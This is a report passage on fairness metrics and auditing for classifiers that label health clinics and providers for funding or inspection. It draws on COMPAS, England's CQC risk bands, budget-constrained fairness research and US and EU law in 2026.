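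Chouldechova examined a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. Because these rates differed, equal precision made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

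Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, deserving cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do undeserving cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of deserving clinics and *y* that of undeserving ones. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

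*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

With a base rate of 50 percent, this simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1. With a base rate of 10 percent, it becomes *x* + 9*y* = 1. Both can be true only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, so every deserving clinic must score 1 and every other clinic 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to decisions by officials, so replacing the model with a committee would not avoid the conflict.

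How much the conflict matters depends on how the label is used. If it brings extra money, the difference between false positive rates of 8.9 and 1.0 percent does little harm to the undeserving clinics, which have no claim to the payment. Wrong payments harm deserving clinics that get nothing because the money has run out. Precision reflects this waste and is the same in both groups, where four of every 40 payments are wrong. A large difference in false positive rates could still do harm if, for example, undeserving clinics in group A used the money to hire nurses away from deserving ones.

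If the label means suspected fraud and brings a payment hold like Minnesota's, the false-positive rate is the chance that an honest provider loses its income. An honest provider in group A would be nine times as likely to lose its income as one in group B. Equal precision would do little to offset this disparity, and the agency should seek better evidence before stopping any payments.

Unequal precision can be misleading too, because precision averages over all labelled clinics, including those far above the threshold. Suppose a state funds every clinic with at least a 50 percent chance of deserving the label, and its estimates are accurate. In one group, every funded clinic has a 90 percent chance, while in another, half have a 90 percent chance and half have exactly 50 percent. Precision is 90 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second, although the state applied the same standard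 to both. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) therefore compares outcomes for cases at the threshold. This is a better test of whether each group faced the same standard, but too few clinics may score near the threshold to give a reliable result.

### Comparing need at equal funding

An agency can also judge an allocation without any labels, by asking whether places that receive the same money have the same need. For every level of funding *m*, the equal-funding test requires:

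average need in group A, among places receiving *m* = average need in group B, among places receiving *m*

This is a form of calibration that compares clinics at equal funding instead of equal scores. The care-management study applied the same logic to patients when it compared how ill Black and White people were at equal scores.

In *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, William Schpero and Paula Chatterjee applied the test to US disproportionate-share payments. They compared the quarter of counties with the largest share of Black residents (28.6 percent on average) with all other counties (2.5 percent on average). The first group received more than twice as much per resident, so by that measure the payments would seem to favour these counties.

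The researchers then sorted counties into five bands by payment per resident, with a sixth for counties that received nothing, and used regression to compare the two groups within bands. The table shows how much higher each measure was in the counties with the largest Black share.

| Measure of need | At equal Medicare payments | At equal Medicaid payments |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated care as a share of hospital expenses | +2.0 points | +1.4 points |
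| Residents without insurance | +2.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Deaths before age 75 per 100,000 residents | +75.8 | +64.2 |
| Adults in fair or poor health | +3.6 points | +3.6 points |

These differences are substantial. The gap of 75.8 premature deaths per 100,000 residents is nearly a fifth of the county average of about 404. Schpero and Chatterjee suggest that one cause is that the formulas rely on how much care people use. The result for uncompensated care is the most direct evidence of a problem, because the payments are meant partly to help with these costs. Hospital supplements can do less to prevent premature deaths, some of which result from car crashes or violence.

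The test can't show why need differs at equal funding. Many counties with large Black populations are in southern states that had not expanded Medicaid by 2019, which raises their uninsured rates regardless of the payment formula. States also use these payments very differently. According to *The Gift That Keeps on Giving*, they made up 97 percent of payments to eligible hospitals in Maine in 2017 and 0.7 percent in Tennessee. Schpero and Chatterjee did not examine differences between states, so comparing counties within the same state would be a useful next step. They also left out hospitals' other supplements, and other income could narrow the gap or widen it. Himmelstein and colleagues found that hospitals with many Black patients earn less per day of care, which makes widening more likely.

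Random measurement error can also produce a gap. Suppose need averages 60 in one group of counties and 40 in another, and a state pays according to a measure that equals true need plus random error. If the error varies as much as true need does within each group, counties measured at 50 have an average true need of about 55 in the first group and 45 in the second. The formula fails the equal-funding test by 10 points, and the first group is needier at every level of funding. However, counties with the same true need get the same measured score on average, and so the same money, whichever group they belong to.

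The error is still worth fixing, because a more accurate measure would send more money to the needier group. But a failed test alone doesn't show that a formula undercounts one group's need. Analysts also need a separate measure of need, such as a health survey, to check whether equally needy places get different scores depending on their group.

The test also does not show whether more money would help or whether earlier money already has. If past payments improved health more in one group of counties than in the other, the first group would now look less needy at the same level of funding.

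Other studies test more directly whether funding matches need. *Cardiovascular equity and health center funding* covered all US federally qualified health centers from 2014 to 2019. It measured need by the share of patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure or diabetes, and found no consistent link with federal funding in later years. Centers apply for competitive grants in which clinical results are generally not an explicit criterion, which makes this finding less surprising. *Structural Discrimination in Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit Spending* found that nonprofit hospitals spent less per resident on community benefits in communities with more minority or socially vulnerable people.

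### The size of the budget and the benefit of the money

Critics object that group metrics ignore budget limits. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, point out that most fairness software doesn't let users specify a budget. A model adjusted to be fair at one threshold may be unfair at the threshold the agency can afford.

Equal recall can also waste a small budget if the agency knows much less about one group. Suppose two regions each have 500 clinics, 100 of them deserving, and the agency can fund 50 in total. In the region with good records, 8 in 10 of the clinics the model picks deserve the money. In the region with poor records, only 2 in 10 do, which is no better than chance.

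| Rule | Funded, good records | Funded, poor records | Deserving clinics reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many as possible | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal recall | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| "Achievable" equal recall | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Equal recall sends most of the money to the region the state knows least about, and most of it is wasted. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that this loss has no upper limit in general. Their alternative, in the last row, compares the number of deserving clinics reached in each region with the number the state could reach by spending the whole budget there, which is 40 in one region and 10 in the other. Funding 25 clinics in each region reaches half of that number in both. With two groups, this rule always reaches at least half as many deserving cases as an allocation without any fairness rule. In the region with poor records,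 though, that is five deserving clinics out of 100, so the state should also pay for better records.

*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports a similar problem in three datasets when an agency can serve only 25 percent of people. Equalising both recall and false-positive rates gave a recall of 24 to 26 percent, about the same as choosing people at random. The paper's compromise method raised recall to 70 percent on income data, but with a gap of 25 percentage points between groups. On diabetes data, recall reached 44 percent with a gap of less than one point, so the conflict between recall and fairness is much worse in some datasets than in others.

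The best evidence comes from programmes with fixed budgets. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four settings: mental health outreach in a Kansas county, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students in El Salvador, and help for school crowdfunding projects. Each had a fixed number of places, such as 500 for the mental health outreach. The researchers lowered the score threshold for the group with lower recall and raised it for the other until recall was equal, keeping the list the same length. They set the thresholds on past data and tested them on later data.

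Before the adjustment, every setting had large gaps in recall. In the mental health programme, recall was at least 40 percent higher for White people than for Black people. The adjustment removed most of the gap, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. These models were reasonably informative about every group, unlike the model for the region with poor records. The researchers also equalised only recall, not false-positive rates. An agency can tell which situation it is in by calculating how many deserving clinics it would reach with and without the adjustment. A US state should take legal advice before setting different thresholds by race, but different thresholds for urban and rural clinics should be much easier to defend.

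Whether equalising recall reduces the number of patients in funded clinics depends on whether the budget limits clinics or patients. In the example with 58 labelled clinics, the state could fund 12 urban and 46 rural clinics instead of 18 and 40. Recall would then be nearly equal, at 60 percent for urban clinics and 58 percent for rural ones, but the funded clinics would have 54,000 fewer patients. If the state pays per patient and can afford 220,000 patients, it could instead fund 16 urban and 60 rural clinics. Recall would be 80 and 75 percent, with no fall in the number of patients, provided that the model could identify the extra rural clinics. The state could also equalise recall by dropping eight urban clinics and adding none, which is known as "levelling down" and would help nobody.

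A second objection is that group metrics don't measure what the money achieves. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) simulated a programme of free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California. With a budget of about $80,000, preventing the most missed hearings per dollar meant spending $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from court. The researchers propose that officials first state how much they value attendance and equal spending, then search for the policy that best fits those preferences. A health agency faces the same choice when a visit costs more at a remote clinic.

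Equal recall may not bring equal benefit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test feverish young children for a urinary tract infection. Its developers removed race from the inputs and added two clinical measures, which made recall more equal between Black children and other children. The estimated gap in expected outcomes fell by more than half, but this change was not statistically significant, so a real improvement is possible but not established. The study also valued outcomes by the cost of care, which is only a rough guide to a child's health.

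Only one of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found measures practical benefit. It is called subgroup net benefit:

net benefit = recall × *p* − FPR × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *w* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct label. In the example with base rates of 50 and 10 percent, setting *w* to 0.5 gives a net benefit of 0.38 per clinic in group A and 0.08 in group B. The total is the same in both groups (36 − 0.5 × 4 = 34), so the difference per clinic reflects the base rates, not worse treatment of group B.

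These objections are strongest where an agency knows what its money achieves. Few agencies know this, but any agency with trustworthy labels can measure recall. Equal recall also follows from a reasonable goal. Goethals and colleagues prove that if an agency spends a fixed budget to minimize harm to the worst-off group, harm will be equal across groups. If harm is defined as the share of deserving clinics missed, recall will be equal too.

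### Choosing a metric

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) developed *Aequitas*, a free tool for checking models for bias. Data scientists and officials told them that there were too many metrics and too little guidance.

A "fairness tree" helps users choose a metric that suits a programme's purpose. The main consideration is which error does more harm. Users should mainly check for people the programme misses if it gives help, and for false alarms if it punishes.

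| Purpose of the label | Costlier error | Metric to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money for a limited number of clinics | Missing a deserving clinic | Recall, weighted by the patients the programme is for |
| Payment holds or penalties | Punishing an honest provider | False-positive rate, then precision |
| Scores that officials use to make their own decisions | Misreading a score | Calibration, then recall |
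| Dividing a budget among all providers | Paying too little for the need | Resources per unit of need, and need at equal funding |
| Any of these, with labels nobody trusts | Repeating past neglect | Selection rates, next to an outside measure of need |

Some metrics, such as the false omission rate (the share of unfunded clinics that deserved money), don't work for small programmes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clinics deserve funding and the state can afford to fund 20. Even if all 20 deserve it, so do 280 of the other 980, or 28.6 percent, which is close to the base rate of 30 percent. *Case Study* (2020), about a Los Angeles programme offering social services to people at risk of returning to jail, rejected this metric for that reason and used recall.

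The agency must also decide how large a gap it will accept. Aequitas lets users set a limit, such as requiring each group's figure to be at least 80 percent of the reference group's. The model in the earlier example would fail this test, because its rural recall of 50 percent is only 56 percent of its urban recall of 90 percent. But a model with recall of 20 percent in both groups would pass. Matos and colleagues suggest prioritizing a minimum acceptable performance for every group. For example, a state might require that, in each region, the deserving clinics its model finds serve at least 70 percent of the low-income patients at all deserving clinics.

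A state that can't meet such a minimum may need more money rather than a better model. If 100 clinics deserve funding and the state can pay for only 40, even a perfect classifier would have a recall of only 40 percent. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two kinds of investment and finds that better prediction is not always more valuable. Before paying for a new model, the state can estimate how many more deserving clinics it would reach if it spent the same sum on grants.

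## Auditing a system before and after it is used

An audit checks whether a classifier, and the payments or inspections based on it, do what the agency intended. It should start before the first label takes effect, because a wrong label can hurt a provider within days. England's health inspectorate did much of its checking too late. In November 2014 it published risk bands for almost every general practice in the country, and within weeks it apologised to 60 of them.

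### Risk bands in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, general practices and care homes. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which scored hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) to help decide which to inspect first. It involved no machine learning. As Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, explain, the CQC gave each trust 0, 1 or 2 points on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff flu vaccination. It then calculated:

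risk score = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

A score of 7 percent or more put a trust in band 1, the highest risk, and a score below 2.5 percent put it in band 6. Griffiths and colleagues compared the bands with the results of 103 later inspections.

| Band before inspection | Performing well | Performing poorly | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (higher risk) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
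| 4–6 (lower risk) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The bands were right for 47.6 percent of these inspections, whereas calling every trust high-risk would have been right for 79.6 percent. Band 1 was somewhat more useful for identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 22 percent of the trusts in it "Inadequate", compared with 9 percent of the rest, but seven of the 13 inadequate trusts were in other bands.

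Griffiths and colleagues suggested trying machine learning on the same indicators. *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) did so and found no useful model. It also reported a simple regression that got every rating right for the first half of the trusts inspected, to which it was fitted. On the second half, the regression got 24 percent right, about one percentage point better than chance. It had 57 indicators to explain about 60 trusts, so it could fit the first half almost perfectly even if the indicators were unrelated to the ratings.

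The results for general practices were only a little better. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) reports a regression that predicted 79.7 percent of 5,988 ratings correctly, but calling every practice "Good" would have been right for 80.5 percent. The regression did not predict "Inadequate" for any of the 172 practices with that rating. Still, 47 percent of the 232 practices it placed in the two lowest ratings belonged there, compared with 15 percent of all practices. An inspector could use such a list to decide which practices to visit first, but it contained only 12 percent of the poorly rated practices.

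The inspections are also an imperfect test. Allen and colleagues cite research in which inspectors rated the same written cases differently, so some of the mismatch may come from the inspectors' ratings rather than the indicators.

None of these studies existed when the CQC published its bands for general practices. It put 1,200 practices in bands 1 and 2 and stressed that the bandings were not judgements, but newspapers reported that one in six practices was a risk to patients, according to Pulse's *CQC bows to pressure and drops risk bandings for GP practices*. Pulse also reported that the CQC admitted it had some of the figures on patients' access to care "the wrong way round".

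In *Intelligent monitoring of GP practices* (2014), a letter sent that December, the Care Quality Commission removed one indicator and corrected four. The regulator moved 60 practices out of the top two bands and seven into a higher-priority band. The letter describes the 60 as less than 1 percent of practices, but they were 5 percent of those the press had called risky. The following March, its *Update to GP Intelligent Monitoring* (2015) announced the end of the bands and apologized to every practice for the language about risk and the analysis of variation.

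The Care Quality Commission (CQC) still scores providers to help inspectors decide where to go first. Its *Risk Categorisation*, a public record from March 2026, describes about 46,000 scores a month. A service that has gone two years without a rating automatically becomes "Very High" risk, which is a useful safeguard against inspecting only providers already under suspicion. The CQC doesn't share the scores outside the organisation, and so it offers no appeals. This protects practices from bad publicity, but they also can't correct errors in their scores.

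The CQC says it compares the scores with inspection results, but the record gives no figures. It is also developing a machine-learning model to prioritise care home inspections. Separately, the government promises in its ten-year health plan an AI warning system that would prompt rapid inspections. In Pulse's *CQC will use AI to prompt inspection*, the chief inspector of primary care said it would not be a surveillance system for catching people out. Publishing a test of the system on past inspections would probably reassure doctors more than this assurance.

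### The audit in order

Published guides cover much of the procedure, but they mostly assume that a tool scores patients rather than providers. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the University of Chicago, advises organisations to list their algorithms, screen them for bias, and adjust or scrap any that are biased, as Medical Device Network reports. The American Hospital Association's *4 Steps to Mitigate Algorithmic Bias* presents the playbook as a guide for hospitals. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (Marshall Chin and colleagues, 2023) gives broader advice, such as involving patients and communities at every stage and stating trade-offs openly. A newer systematic review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, also focuses on unequal diagnosis and treatment of patients.

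An audit designed for patients needs changes before it works for clinics. A hospital can compare thousands of patients with similar scores, while a state may have only a few hundred clinics, so chance affects the results more. Auditors also have to trace how a clinic's label changes its funding and how that funding affects its patients. Mathauer and Oranje name unequal treatment of providers as a risk of using machine learning to design payments, but they offer questions for policymakers, such as who should be liable for errors, rather than a way to test for unequal treatment.

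The table sets out an audit for a state that wants to replace its existing rule with a classifier to pick 60 of 400 clinics for extra money. The state should write down every limit before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to accept whatever gap the model has.

| Stage | What to ask for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written goal | One sentence naming whose care should improve, signed by a responsible official | Nobody can explain how the model's target serves that goal |
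| Data and labels | Who recorded each field and label, when and why, and which clinics are missing | Nobody knows how clinics got their training labels, or a spot check finds systematic errors |
| Replay | The clinics the model would have chosen in past years, next to those the existing rule chose | The model finds no more deserving clinics for the same money |
| Error rates | Missed clinics and false alarms by region, size, billing method and patient group | Any group falls below the agreed minimum |
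| Gains and losses | Every clinic whose funding would change, with the reason | The losers turn out to be as needy as the gainers |
| Pilot | Results from regions with the new labels and similar regions without them | The intended patients get no more care |
| Monitoring | The same figures every year, plus checks on randomly chosen clinics | A figure crosses its limit and nobody acts |
| Appeals | Reasons for each label, waiting times and results by size of clinic | Clinics can't see their data, or lose money before a decision |

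A simple spot check of ten practices' original survey results against the CQC's file would have had a good chance of revealing that some figures were reversed. It is also worth counting the practices excluded because of missing data. The CQC had blanked one indicator for 1,200 practices with few emergency cancer admissions, so Allen and colleagues left that indicator out. They still had to exclude 872 of 6,860 practices because of gaps in the other indicators. A state that handled blanks in the same way would have no score for about one practice in eight.

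For the replay, analysts should test the model on data from later years than those it was trained on. They also need an independent measure of which providers deserved the money, such as a review of each clinic by people who don't know which method chose it.

To compare the old rule with the model, reviewers need to visit only the clinics that one method chose and the other didn't, which costs less than visiting all 400. Suppose each method chooses 60 clinics, and 45 are on both lists. The shared clinics can't make one list better than the other, so reviewers visit the 15 that each method chose alone, or 30 in total. If 12 of the model's 15 deserve the money and six of the old rule's do, the model looks better. But if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large in either direction would still arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the state should compare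 them on more than one past year before deciding.

Officials can also use the same visits to see which clinics would lose funding. If 15 would, and nine of those are in one rural region, officials should find out why before they approve the model. The cause may be a real change in need or only a change in billing.

A replay can't show whether the money improves care, which is why the state also needs a pilot. It can draw lots to decide which counties start first, as long as it measures results in the others too. The number of counties matters more than the number of people surveyed, because people in the same county tend to be alike:

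effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of people surveyed, *m* is the number in each county and *r* measures how alike people in a county are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.05, surveying 1,000 children in 10 counties gives as much information as surveying 168 unrelated children. Surveying 1,000 children in 50 counties gives as much information as surveying 513 unrelated children.

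After launch, one named official should have the power to stop its use, and the state should keep the old rule ready to replace the model. The Care Quality Commission's *Our work with The King's Fund on our regulatory model* recommends evaluating data models continually and combining data with direct contact with the people involved. Auditors can also learn from appeals. If half of them succeed, the labels are taking effect too early. But small clinics may file few appeals only because nobody there has time to write one, so auditors should also check some clinics that didn't appeal.

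### When race or income is not recorded

Auditors often can't calculate error rates for groups of patients because the records leave out race or income. In the US, a common substitute for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. It combines a patient's surname and address:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The first term comes from census tables of surnames. The second is the share of the group's national population that lives in the patient's area. For simplicity, suppose there are only two groups, and 40 percent of people with the patient's surname are Black and 60 percent are White. The patient's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the patient is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2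 + 0.6), or 67 percent.

Auditors should add up these probabilities instead of assigning each patient to the most likely group. A clinic with 300 such patients probably has about 200 Black patients, but assigning each one to the most likely group would count all 300 as Black.

The method works better for Hispanic and Asian patients, who often have distinctive surnames, than for Black patients, who share many surnames with White patients. It works poorly for Native American and multiracial people, and can give misleading results for people who take a spouse's surname. Adding up probabilities also treats people with the same surname and address as equally likely to attend a funded clinic, whatever their race. If Black patients are less likely to attend one than White neighbours with the same surname, the estimated gap will be too small.

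Sometimes an auditor can avoid that assumption by calculating the smallest and largest gaps that the data allow. In this invented example, the state knows each area's racial make-up from the census and how many patients attend funded clinics, but not which patients are Black.

| | Patients | Black patients | Patients at funded clinics | Black patients at funded clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 200 to 300 |
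| Area 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 0 to 100 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 200 to 400 |

Area 1 has only 100 patients who aren't Black, so at least 200 of the 300 patients at its funded clinics must be Black. Across both areas, 20 to 40 percent of Black patients attend funded clinics, compared with 50 to 70 percent of other patients. The rate for Black patients is therefore at least 10 and at most 50 percentage points lower. Assuming that Black patients and other patients in the same area are equally likely to attend a funded clinic would give a single estimate of 24 points.

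These bounds are informative only where groups live mostly in separate areas. If the two areas were 60 and 40 percent Black, the gap could be anywhere from 90 points against Black patients to 50 points in their favour.

An estimated range can still be enough to act on. US tax records don't include race, but in 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues combined names and addresses with a smaller set of records that included race. They estimated that the tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

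Medicaid enrolment and census data for patients' addresses give only a rough guide to patients' income. A short survey asking patients at 30 randomly chosen clinics for their race and household income would help check estimates of both. Auditors should not share the answers or any estimates of race with the team that trains the classifier, unless the state has decided that the model may use them.

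### What the law requires in late 2026

The US rule closest to requiring such an audit is the one that implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find "patient care decision support tools" with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. A court struck out other parts of the rule in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

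The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) clearly covers the agencies that label providers, but probably not the labels. It applies to all the operations of state Medicaid programmes and of the federal health department, HHS. But it defines the tools it regulates as ones used "to support clinical decision-making". HHS takes this phrase to mean clinical decisions that affect patient care, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A classifier that decides which clinics get a grant supports a budget decision.

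The rule can arguably be read more widely. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists "healthcare operations" among the possible uses of these tools. A label could also come under the rule later, for example if a hospital used it to decide where to refer patients. Even then, a model that used only billing counts would not trigger the duty to look for risky tools, because billing counts don't measure race, though they may stand in for it. Income isn't a protected characteristic under the rule.

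Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to a funding programme, whatever tool it uses, but it is harder to say whether an unintended disparity breaks the law. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact liability" in its rules under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race and national origin. Those rules had prohibited some policies with discriminatory effects, even if nobody intended them. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without public consultation. A formula that sends less money to clinics with many Black patients, without anyone intending it, is therefore much harder to challenge under those rules. It is less clear how far the change affects Section 1557, which bans discrimination on the same grounds and others.

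Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gives federal agencies wider duties. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, an individual's or organisation's access to government programmes. This could cover a system that CMS uses to label clinics. CMS would then have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. But the memorandum doesn't bind states or private insurers, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

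The European Union's AI Act has a gap similar to the one in the Section 1557 rule, because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ranking clinics for funding. The list does include helping public authorities decide whether individuals qualify for essential services such as health care, pricing people's health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Even for the listed uses, the main duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

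Data protection law may not require an audit either. The CQC concluded that its risk scores needed no data protection impact assessment, and recorded that the models use no personal data. A government that wants an audit of provider labels will probably have to require one in the law that sets up the funding or in its contract with the vendor.

### Who should do the audit

The agency has the records and can change the payment rule, so it has to do much of the auditing. But officials who have spent two years and a large budget on a classifier may be reluctant to find that the old rule was better. A vendor knows the model best but has even more to lose from a bad result. It should supply its code, training data and test results, and someone else should judge them.

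The English evidence supports using outside auditors. Two university teams were able to show that Intelligent Monitoring did not predict inspection results because the CQC had published both its indicators and its ratings. No one outside the CQC can repeat the test on the current scores unless the CQC shares them. It could give them to researchers in confidence, or publish them after a few years, to avoid headlines about practices' current risk.

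Outsiders also miss problems that providers notice. Doctors objected to the practice bands before any academic had tested them, and a clinic's manager may spot in minutes that the state has recorded the wrong number of visits. Clinics should therefore see their data before the labels take effect. Their complaints are less reliable for judging whether the whole system is fair, because each clinic wants the label that brings it more money, and a hospital group with lawyers will complain more effectively than a two-dentist practice.

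Patients and community groups have less say in most audits, although they know best who has given up looking for a dentist. They can contribute most at the start, when the state sets its goal and decides how many deserving clinics it is acceptable to miss in each region. Their comments on a finished model are much less useful, because by then the important choices are hard to change.

It would be sensible for the agency to run the checks each year and for an independent body, such as a public audit office or a university, to repeat the replay before launch. That body needs the right to publish its findings and to delay the launch if the model fails, which voluntary guides can't give it. Emily Bembeneck, who co-wrote the playbook, makes a similar point in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*: "We think one of the best ways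 to address algorithmic bias is better regulation."
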